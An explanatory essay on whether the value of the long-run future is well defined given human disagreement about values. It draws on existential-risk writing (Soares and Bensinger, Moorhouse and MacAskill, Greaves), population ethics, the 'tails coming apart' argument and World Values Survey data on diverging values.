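# Human disagreement about values and whether the value of the future is well defined

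## What it means to measure the value of the future

The value of the future is how good or bad everything that happens from now on will be. Philosophers and writers on existential risk often treat it as a quantity, as when they speak of humanity's potential, the fraction of it that a catastrophe would destroy, or a best possible future against which others are measured. But people disagree about what makes a future good. Some care most about happiness, others about freedom, the worship of God, wild nature or the absence of suffering. If they judge futures by different standards, there may be no single quantity they are all measuring. Whether there is one is partly a question for ethics and partly one for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

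The question became a practical problem in 2022, when Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay on how well the long-run future might go. They sorted possible outcomes for our "universe-shard" into seven bins. Our universe-shard is the part of the universe that humanity could in principle reach before it meets the cosmic event horizon or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation.

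| Bin | What puts a future in it |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about |
| Weak utopia | 5% or more of that value goes missing, but the outcome is no worse than a shard full of computers running glorious, merely human civilisations, with more fulfilling lives and far less pointless misfortune |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but no worse than a shard full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
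| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good, no worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty shard, but short of strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Only the top boundary is a percentage. Most of the others compare a future with a described scene or with an empty universe, and the two kinds of boundary may conflict on some ethical views. For someone who thinks that the glorious human civilisations already capture 97% of the possible value, the weak utopia bin is empty, because no future can be at least that good and still miss 5% of the value.

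Bensinger asked Soares how likely each bin was in four scenarios: humans build superintelligent AI that aims at what they would ideally want, humans never build such AI, an alien species takes over with the help of its own superintelligent AI, and humans build superintelligent AI that aims at something else. Readers could enter their own probabilities. One reader started the form but gave up, asking whether forecasters should use their own values or some average of everyone's, and whether other people thought the answers would be the same under any definition of value. The reader complained that the form combined the question of what is valuable with the question of how likely humanity is to get it.

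Bensinger replied that the essay did not define "value" at that point, so readers should use their own conception of it to judge which outcomes would be better or worse. His own shorthand for "good" is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity's wishes would agree on after idealisation. Bensinger's approach lets everyone fill in the form, but two people who write "30%" beside "strong utopia" may be forecasting different events.

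### Rankings of futures and facts about them

Bensinger asked each reader to supply an axiology, the part of an ethical view that ranks states of the world as better or worse. An ethical view usually contains more than an axiology. It may include rules, such as a ban on killing one person to save five, that can forbid an act even when the axiology ranks its result highest.

Whether any axiology is the correct one is a separate question, on which moral realists and anti-realists disagree. From here on, "realists" means people who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Realism* starts with a weaker definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and at least some of them are true, and says that some accounts also require independence from human thought.

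The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts anti-realists by what they deny. Suppose someone says "a galaxy of flourishing people is better than an empty one". A noncognitivist thinks the speaker is not trying to report a fact and, on most versions of the theory, is expressing an attitude. An error theorist thinks the speaker is trying to report a moral fact but fails, because there are none. Other anti-realists accept that there are moral facts but hold that these are not objective. On their view, the sentence may be true, but its truth depends on something about us, such as what a person or a culture approves of.

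All of these people can rank possible futures. An error theorist, for example, may want a galaxy full of flourishing people as much as any realist does, and can rank it above the alternatives. So we can start measuring the value of futures from a ranking and leave open what, if anything, makes that ranking correct.

### From a ranking to a number

Ranking futures establishes which are better, but a claim about 95% also depends on how much better they are. The usual way to measure this is to rank gambles along with certain outcomes, as *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) does. The paper counts future X as twice as good as future Y when a 50-50 gamble between X and near-term extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. If the gamble is better than Y, then X is more than twice as good as Y.

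For this to give consistent numbers, the ranking must meet four conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. It must be complete (any two prospects compare as better, worse or equally good) and transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). It must be continuous, so that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It must also satisfy independence, so that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles in the same proportion never reverses their order. If a ranking meets all four conditions, it has a value function V such that the better prospect always has the higher expected V.

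Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so two points have to be fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero with no morally valuable successor. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is possible but would take exceptional luck. A eutopia is a future with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

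Written out for any ethical view i and any future x, the share of potential value is

share of x for view i = (Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(extinction)) / (Vᵢ(best by i) − Vᵢ(extinction)).

The quotient of two differences in value does not depend on the choice of zero and unit. If we replace V with aV + b, where a is positive, b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the quotient. Similarly, the temperature halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water is 50 degrees Celsius or 122 degrees Fahrenheit, but it is halfway on both scales.

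The formula can also be read as a gamble, which a note to the full text, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, describes as a way to elicit the number. A person compares getting future x for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The share is the value of p at which the two seem equally good, which is the solution to V(x) = p·V(best) + (1 − p)·V(extinction). A person who would need at least an 80% chance of the best feasible future before giving up x is scoring x at 80%.

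Futures worse than extinction get negative shares, which are found by comparing certain extinction with a gamble. Suppose that, on some view, certain extinction is exactly as good as a 75% chance of the best feasible future and a 25% chance of some dystopia. Then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × V(dystopia) = 0, so the dystopia scores −3, or −300%, which shows that shares can fall below −100%. A future better than the benchmark can also score a little over 100%, because the benchmark is a percentile and not a physical maximum.

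Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a world could be wonderful in absolute terms and still reach only a small fraction of the value that was possible. On their scale, anyone who places such a world below 54% should rank a gamble with a 60% chance of a future at 90% and a 40% chance of extinction above the certainty of that world. Many people will find this hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that ranking the gamble higher does not oblige anyone to take it, since a person might think it very wrong to run such risks on behalf of others. They also attach no special importance to the thresholds, and they count a rise from 10% to 20% as worth the same as one from 45% to 55%.

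Soares and Bensinger do not say how to compute their 95%. Under the formula, a strong utopia for view i is any future whose share for view i is at least 95%, and every strong utopia for that view is also a eutopia for it. The two schemes do not match perfectly, because Soares and Bensinger draw the line between "meh" and dystopia at an empty universe-shard, and human extinction need not leave the shard empty if aliens later fill it. The difference is small for most purposes, but it matters to anyone who thinks that aliens are likely and that they are likely to do well or likely to do terrible things.

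Each view now has its own set of strong utopias, and the question is whether any future is in all of them. A hypothetical example shows why this is a better question than whether people agree on the best future.

| Future | Share for view 1 | Share for view 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 100% |
| C | 96% | 95% |

The best future according to each view is a poor one according to the other, but Future C is a strong utopia according to both. If C were not feasible, the two views would have no strong utopia in common, even though neither view had changed. So whether they share one depends on what is feasible as well as on what people value.

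The same point explains how Bensinger's reply affects the forecasts. Suppose two readers each give strong utopia a 30% chance, and both have judged the odds correctly. If they count exactly the same futures as strong utopias, there is a 30% chance that both get what they hoped for. If no future counts as a strong utopia for both, that chance is zero, and there is a 60% chance that one of them does. The average of their answers is 30% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

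### Four meanings of "not well defined"

People who doubt that the value of the future is well defined may be making any of four claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The most sweeping claim is that there is no fact of the matter about how valuable a future is. Error theorists believe this, and so do noncognitivists if "fact" means the kind of thing a moral sentence could report. On the error theory, it is never true that a future has realised 95% of its potential value, because nothing has the kind of value that the statement refers to. We can still apply the formula, since it needs only someone's ranking of futures, but the result describes that ranking and has no authority over people who rank futures differently.

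A milder claim is that the future has a value, but only relative to a view. Similarly, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. If the claim is right, the phrase "the future's potential value" is incomplete unless a view is named, and the reader who asked whose values to use was asking for the missing part. A realist who thinks that one axiology is correct can use the formula without accepting this claim, by holding that every view yields a number but only one of the numbers is the value of the future.

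A single view may also be unable to rank some pairs of futures. Imagine one civilisation devoted to art and another to contemplation, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the first would make it better than the second. Many people would say that it does not, and that the two were therefore never equal. The procedure for finding p fails for a view like this. At low values of p the certain future is better, at high values the gamble is better, and in between, say from 70% to 97%, there may be a range where neither is better and they are not equal. On that view, there is then no answer to whether the certain future is a strong utopia. A realist can face the same problem if the true axiology leaves some pairs of futures unranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable. Their notes also mention people who reject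 the idea of impartial goodness altogether and so have no ranking to start from.

Finally, even if every view had a complete ranking and a precise number for each future, there might be no common scale between views. The formula can hide this because it gives every view a range from 0 to 100%, which treats the distance from extinction to the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this an entirely arbitrary choice when the aim is to weigh views against one another. They also think it implausible. For example, around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had supposed. On a view where value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better than previously thought, so any good deed of known size shrank to less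 than a billionth of its old share of the range. A person who divided her confidence between that view and others, and compared them by shares, would have had to give that view almost no weight because the universe was larger than expected.

Each view scores futures on its own scale, so a future that scores 60% on one view and 40% on another has not done more good by the first view than by the second. We can still look for a future that belongs to both sets, because it only has to score 95% or more on each view's scale. But adding the scores, or trading a loss on one view against a gain on another, requires a common scale.

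Ignorance is a different problem from all four. Before anyone had surveyed the Himalayas, people were wrong about which mountain was the highest, but its height was still well defined. We are ignorant about the future in at least two ways. We do not know what will happen or what is feasible, and, if realism is true, we may not know which axiology is correct. Soares acknowledged the first kind of ignorance when he warned that his own probabilities were rough and off the cuff. Ignorance does enter into the definition of the best feasible future, which is a percentile of a probability distribution. Forethought's notes call this distribution "pseudo-objective" because it belongs to an imagined observer who is much better informed than we are but still cannot foresee the outcome of chaotic processes. How much that observer knows is partly up to whoever imagines them, so the benchmark is somewhat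 loosely defined even for a single view with no gaps.

### Why "potential" does not avoid the problem

Describing the value of the future as "potential" can leave a value judgement unstated, because the word sounds factual. An acorn has the potential to become an oak whether or not anybody likes oaks. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into this discussion, wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically curtail "its potential". The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets that wording beside his later phrase, "potential for desirable future development", which makes the value judgement explicit. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* leaves out "desirable" and refers to the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential".

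*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers three ways to define the potential that humanity loses in an existential catastrophe. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the dictators took over, but the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. The second definition is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. This also fails to count the takeover, which is a disaster because humanity will not follow that course. Greaves prefers the third definition, which is simply the expected value of the future. All three require a prior judgement about which futures are better, and by how much.

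Greaves counts an event as a catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a large fraction (she suggests 90%, or 50%) of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would take away. That amount, like the denominator of the share formula, is a difference between the value of a future and the value of extinction, so, as Greaves observes, we can talk about fractions of it without a privileged zero. The two scales differ at the top, which on Greaves's scale is the current expected value of the future. Suppose that the future's expected share is now 20%. On Greaves's reading of "potential", a future that realised 95% of it would have a share of only 19%, which is too low to call a strong utopia. The phrase in Soares and Bensinger's top bin makes sense only if "potential value" means something like the value of the best feasible future.

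Putting extinction at the bottom of the scale is also a value judgement. Greaves assumes, for simplicity, that early extinction would be enormously bad, but lists people who would disagree. Some theories of population ethics give little weight to people who would never exist. Some views give preventing suffering a very strong priority over happiness, and some writers hold that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us. If extinction is as good as the best feasible future on one of these views, the denominator of the share formula is zero, so shares are undefined on that view. Greaves says that people who do not mind extinction would need a different benchmark, and that the right one depends on why they do not mind it.

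People can disagree even about what counts as extinction. Greaves does not count it as a loss in itself if other intelligent and sentient beings take our place, and Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether there is a "morally valuable successor". If machines replaced humanity, one person could value that outcome at zero while another saw it as the start of a eutopia. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues more generally that what we mean by "humanity" depends on what we value about humans.

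Greaves doubts that defining existential catastrophe without evaluative words gains much. People could then agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but still disagree about how bad those events are. If the term instead means something terrible by definition, they could agree that an existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events are examples. The same choice arises for strong utopia, since people will dispute whether it is worth having if it is defined by a list of features. If it is defined as 95% of potential value, everyone will want it but disagree about what it looks like.

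## How ethical views score the same future differently

Three made-up futures show how far apart the scores can be. Future C has 10¹¹ people, all of whom flourish. Future T has 10²⁰ very simple minds that feel bliss and do nothing else. Future W has 10¹⁵ people, of whom 99% flourish and 1% are miserable.

This comparison uses three ethical views. A total hedonist adds up all happiness and subtracts all unhappiness, wherever they occur. Someone with a bounded view thinks total value has an upper limit. In the version used here, only flourishing lives like ours count, and n of them are worth n/(n + 10⁹), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A third person adds things up as the hedonist does but gives misery 1,000 times the weight. For simplicity, each flourishing life or blissful mind counts as one unit of happiness, and each miserable life counts as one unit of misery. Extinction scores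 zero, and whichever of the three futures scores highest on a view stands in for the best feasible future on that view.

| Future | Total hedonist view | Bounded view | Misery-weighted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0000001% | 99% | 0.0000001% |
| T | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| W | 0.001% | 100% | −0.009% |

No future in the table is a strong utopia for all three people. T is the only strong utopia on the two total views, but on the bounded view it is no better than extinction. C scores 99% on the bounded view and almost nothing on the others. W is worse than extinction on the misery-weighted view, because its 990 trillion units of happiness do not make up for 10 trillion miserable lives that count a thousand times each.

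The exact units matter little, since T would still be best on both total views even if a simple mind's bliss counted for a ten-thousandth as much as a flourishing life. The table leaves out futures that split their resources between minds like T's and people like C's. These futures become important once people can trade.

### Which lives count, and how they add up

The hedonist and the holder of the bounded view disagree about T partly because they disagree about wellbeing. For a hedonist, a life goes well if it feels good. On an objective list theory, it also needs things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and T's minds have none of these. On a third theory, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay that the choice between these theories now makes little difference to how to help people, since money,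 education and health usually help on all three. The choice could matter much more to a civilisation able to design new kinds of mind, because it could make beings that are blissful but know nothing and love nobody. A universe of such beings might lose almost everything of value on an objective list theory, while a hedonist might see a universe of rich human lives as a huge waste of resources that could have made more bliss.

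People who agree about wellbeing can still disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes, which is the subject of population ethics. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On the average view, only the mean counts, so C and T tie at 1 and W gets 0.98. If an empty future counts as zero, all three are strong utopias on the average view, although they differ in size by a factor of up to a billion.

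A critical-level view counts only the part of each life's wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the wellbeing in a flourishing life, and each of T's minds runs so briefly that its whole life contains a hundredth. On this view, every one of those minds makes the world worse, and T is a catastrophe even though everyone in it is always blissful.

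Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On a strict version, creating a happy person does no good, because that person would not otherwise have existed to miss anything. Almost no one in C, T and W exists yet, so on this view the futures differ from extinction mainly in how they affect people already alive. Many people who hold such views add that creating a miserable person does harm. For them, W is much worse than extinction, however well the other 99% live.

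The best-known objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any population of very happy people, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In our example, if each of T's minds felt only a millionth of a unit of contentment, T would still score a thousand times as high as C on the total hedonist view.

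This conclusion is hard to avoid even if one rejects the total view because of it. The following numerical argument is in the tradition of Parfit's.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people with wellbeing 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion people at 101, plus 10 trillion others at 1 |
| Z | All the people in A+, each at 1.2 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because total wellbeing is higher, average wellbeing rises from about 1.1 to 1.2, and everyone is equally well off. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

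Each way to avoid ranking Z above A has a drawback. The average view ranks A+ below A, since the average falls from 100 to about 1.1. But it also implies that, given a million people at 100, adding one tormented person at −100 is better than adding a million people at 50, because the first barely changes the average and the second lowers it to 75. A strict person-affecting view that adds up gains and losses accepts both the step from A to A+ and the step from A+ to Z. Yet it ranks A above Z, because the people in A would lose almost everything and the view ignores anyone who wouldn't exist in A. This ranking is circular, so it fails one of the conditions for a value function and the share formula can't be applied to it.

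From 2000 onwards the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned puzzles like these into a series of impossibility theorems. Each takes a short list of conditions that seem hard to deny and proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy them all. Roughly, the conditions rule out versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, forbid a preference for adding tormented lives over good ones, and require a little concern for equality and for people who are badly off. Some ranking could still be correct, because one of the conditions may be false, and defenders of the total view think the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion is the false one. But every theory has to give up something that most people find compelling. Logic doesn't settle which condition to reject, so people who have thought equally hard can rank C, T and W differently.

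### Whether value has a ceiling

The constant in the bounded view's formula, 10⁹, sets how quickly value levels off. C has a hundred times that many people, so it is nearly at the ceiling. If we raise only the constant, to 10¹², C falls from 99% to about 9%. The same lives are good under both versions, and more of them is better, but C is a strong utopia under one and a poor outcome under the other. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gave strong utopia a probability of under 1% or over 10%, depending on where utility is bounded. Two forecasters could therefore differ that much even if they agreed about what will happen.

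People want a ceiling on value because views without one can be fanatical. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live very happy and free lives, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, without war or environmental destruction. On an unbounded view, where value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with what the affectable universe could hold. That universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone with this view should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would consider that a good reason to reject the view.

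But a ceiling does not necessarily remove the problem. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and other civilisations exist far away, humanity can add only a little to a very large total. Over such a small addition, a curve that levels off is nearly straight, so value rises almost in proportion to the number of flourishing people. Suppose that 10³⁰ flourishing lives exist elsewhere and the bounded formula covers all of them. Adding W's flourishing people is then worth about 9,900 times as much as adding C's, because there are 9,900 times as many of them. The bounded view now behaves like an unbounded one, and C drops from 99% to about 0.01%.

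To avoid this, a person could apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. C then keeps its 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. A person who holds one could prefer a prospect even though another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. It is also odd for the importance of a billion flourishing people to depend on whether their ancestors came from Earth.

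### How heavily suffering weighs

The hedonist and the person who gives misery extra weight agree about C and T, where nobody suffers, but disagree about W, which has 99 flourishing people for every miserable one. Anyone who gives misery more than 99 times the weight of happiness will think W is worse than extinction.

W's scores on both total views are tiny because T is so much bigger. If W were as large as T, with 10²⁰ people and the same 1% in misery, the hedonist would score it at 98% and call it a strong utopia. The misery-weighted score would be −901%, about nine times as bad as T is good. These two people want the same best future, count the same lives and agree on every fact, but one of them would choose extinction over a future that the other finds nearly perfect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a real example of this split in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the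 age of AGI*. Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering alike, and negative utilitarians, who care only or mainly about suffering, often think in the same style and write for the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would pursue bliss and the negative utilitarians would pursue nothingness.

On a bounded view, the score also depends on whether bad things are subtracted before or after the ceiling is applied. In what Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods and put the result through the bounded formula. In separate aggregation, we put the goods and the bads through the formula separately and then subtract the bads. The bounded view in our table left out misery. If we count misery jointly, W still scores about 100%, because 980 trillion net units are far above the ceiling's constant. If we count it separately,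 the goods in W come to 0.999999 and the bads to 0.9999, because ten trillion miserable people are also far above the constant. The difference is about 0.0001, so W's score falls to about 0.01%.

With separate aggregation, a billion miserable people, or one person in a million, would be enough to halve W's value. To count as a strong utopia, a future of W's size would have to contain fewer than about 53 million miserable people out of 10¹⁵. So a view that seemed easy to satisfy, since it gave C nearly full value, turns out to require large civilisations to remove almost all misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many people would set no lower limit on value, because doubling the size of any dystopia seems to make it twice as bad. Without a lower limit, even fewer bad lives would be enough to spoil the future.

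Joint aggregation is less strict, but it has a peculiar result that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of bad ones that exactly cancel out, so that it is no better than extinction. On a joint view that counts a common-sense utopia as a eutopia, adding one such utopia around a single star makes the whole future a eutopia. Separate aggregation seems more natural to Moorhouse and MacAskill, and I can see why most people who picture the million bad galaxies would agree.

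### Why the gap widens when someone optimises

These disagreements rarely matter in ordinary life, so they are easy to overlook. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart imagine a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would see the other's future as a radical loss.

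Part of the explanation is statistical. *Why the tails come apart* (2015), by a writer known on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, explains why the person who is best on one measure is seldom the best on another, even when the two are closely correlated. In its toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. Those 500 probably include someone who is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and that person will be richer than a typical member of the most intelligent ten.

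The same reasoning applies if we replace the people with possible futures and the measures with two ethical views. Suppose there are a million options, and their scores on each view follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9 between the views. The best option on the first view will be about 4.86 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on the second view is the correlation times that figure, 0.9 × 4.86 = 4.38. The second view's own best option also scores about 4.86, so the first view's favourite gets 90% of the maximum, counting the average option as zero. (Thrasymachus states the rule in terms of R-squared, but the multiplier is the correlation itself.)

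Losing 10% is enough to miss strong utopia, though few people would call it a disaster. The loss is larger if value rises steeply with the score. Suppose value is the exponential of twice the score, so that each extra standard deviation multiplies it by about 7.4. By the second view's standard, the first view's favourite is then typically worth about 38% of the best option (e^(2 × (4.38 − 4.86))). The typical figure falls as the number of options grows, from about 52% with a thousand options to about 24% with a trillion. A civilisation with more power to choose its future has more options, so its choice of whose standard to follow matters more.

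Someone could instead look for an option that does well on both views. When value is proportional to the score, the option with the highest average across the two views should get about 97% on each, which is enough for a strong utopia. In the exponential case, it typically gets only about 78%. So whether two highly correlated views share a strong utopia depends on how steeply value rises near the top.

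All of this assumes the correlation of 0.9 holds however far out we go. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives reasons to doubt that for ethics. Alexander starts with happiness. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come top for positive emotion and African countries for a sense of meaning. We learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and these cases don't determine which of the three the word refers to. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier without noticing that they had different concepts.

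Alexander thinks that we learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow rule-based ethics agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because any system that disagreed would have seemed implausible from the start. Taken to extremes, the same systems recommend a universe of rats on heroin, endless songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, or strict libertarianism. He compares them to Bay Area train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. He doubts that diverging tails are the right metaphor, because people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, whereas a believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, not just second best. Similarly, T gets 100% on one view in our table and 0% on another, which is nothing like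 what we would expect from views with a correlation of 0.9.

The split can also happen within one person. Alexander says he has intuitions in favor of following all the lines at once, so any future that perfectly follows one of them seems repugnant to him. If so, he has no single complete ranking of extreme futures to put into the share formula. He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that ethics depends on our own conception of morality.

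*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes part of his evidence, arguing that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated everywhere because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity. If that is right, happiness is a poor example of measures that diverge only at the extremes, and some of the things people value conflict well before anyone tries to optimise the universe.

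Carlsmith describes a more general version of the worry, called extremal Goodhart after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Two standards may agree closely on the options people usually consider, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where that agreement can break down completely. In the worst case, the best option by one standard is no better by the other than a random option. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. But he sees no reason it would apply only to differences between humans and machines. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other considers worthless.

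### Fussy views and fragile value

Views also differ in how wide a range of futures comes near the best by their standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if that range is wide and fussy if it is narrow. To test this, they suppose that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures, by its standards, would then be very unlikely, say below 1%. Two easygoing views have a fair chance of sharing a strong utopia by luck, while two fussy views probably share one only if they are fussy about the same things.

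A view can be fussy because of how it combines different goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones or of happy, diverse drones would then fall far short. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, and their figures fit a model with five factors. The average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile 0.48. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.1, the product is 0.1, although the average of the factors is 0.82.

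The share of futures that score well depends heavily on whether the model multiplies its five factors or averages them. If we multiply them, about 1.5% of random futures are worth at least half as much as the best feasible future, taken as the 99.9th percentile. If we average them, the figure is about 69%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with examples like a person whose life is excellent except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best life. This is persuasive for depression, which tends to ruin everything else, but less so for diversity, since many people would think a galaxy of happy clones was still worth a good deal.

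Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that unbounded views are fussy for a different reason. When value is proportional to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources humanity could reach and put them to nearly the best use. They think a few uses of resources are probably far better than the rest. As evidence, they cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the best things a future civilisation could make, because it relies on memory and measures intensity, not value. But even a modest gap would support their conclusion. If most uses achieve less than half the value of the best one per unit of resources, a civilisation that spreads across the universe without aiming at the best use will probably not be mostly great.

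Most bounded views are fussy too. Those that apply the ceiling to the whole universe behave like unbounded views, and those that count goods and bads separately give a low score to any future with even rare misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the remaining easygoing views put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and count goods and bads together, and they find such views implausible. A reader who thinks the common-sense utopia is nearly perfect may well conclude that the argument proves too much, and that one of the objections to easygoing views is weaker than it looks.

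Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the more sweeping claim in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. His examples remove one value and keep the rest. Without boredom, a mind might replay a single perfect experience forever. Without a concern for reality, it might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. Without any concern for conscious experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one such change would destroy all value, but not that every one would.

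His examples concern minds with alien goals, but some also describe disagreements between humans. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience or a life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be almost worthless. T, our total hedonist's favourite, is very close to what Yudkowsky was warning about.

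Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the examples prove much about small differences in values. She argues that setting a value to zero is a large change, and that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet machine-learning systems trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory. She finds it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and wonders whether valuing satisfaction a little more relative to joy could ruin the cosmos.

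Grace's analogy works for typical faces, but the argument from diverging tails is about extremes. A closer comparison would be with the most face-like image a system could find by searching as hard as possible. Still, Grace is right that close agreement can be enough, provided it holds for every feasible future. If two people's scores never differ by more than five percentage points, each person's best future scores at least 95% with the other and is a strong utopia for both. Agreement about poverty, theft and charity doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only a small and familiar part of the range of feasible futures.

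Grace also observes that human values form a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. Leaving the future to a machine whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. The larger the region, the less reassuring this is. If the region contains both the total hedonist and the holder of the bounded view, a future shaped by someone else's values could be worth 100% or nothing.

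## How far people's values differ in fact

The size of that region among living people is partly an empirical question. Researchers have rarely asked the public to rank whole futures, so most of the evidence comes from questions about narrower topics, such as divorce, car crashes and whether human extinction would be bad. People can agree about many of these and still want very different futures.

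### What people approve of in different countries

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people in about 100 countries many of the same questions. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. They used the 40 questions that appeared in every round, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. If the standard deviation of those averages rises over time, the countries' values are diverging.

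The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The seven questions on which answers diverged most all concerned individual freedom versus obedience to the group: homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. The spread on homosexuality grew by 141% between the first round and the last. The share of Australians who named obedience as a quality that matters in a child fell from 39% when interviewers first asked to 18% in the most recent round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

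Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. From 2000 to about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that values favouring individual freedom were rising in almost every nation he studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If so, some of the divergence may be temporary, with slower countries following the same path. Jackson and Medvedev are less sure there is one path. In their data, the averages for Asia and Africa barely changed on the seven most divergent questions, and rising wealth was associated with a shift towards individual freedom mainly in the West. Forty years of data are not enough to establish whether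 countries are following the same path.

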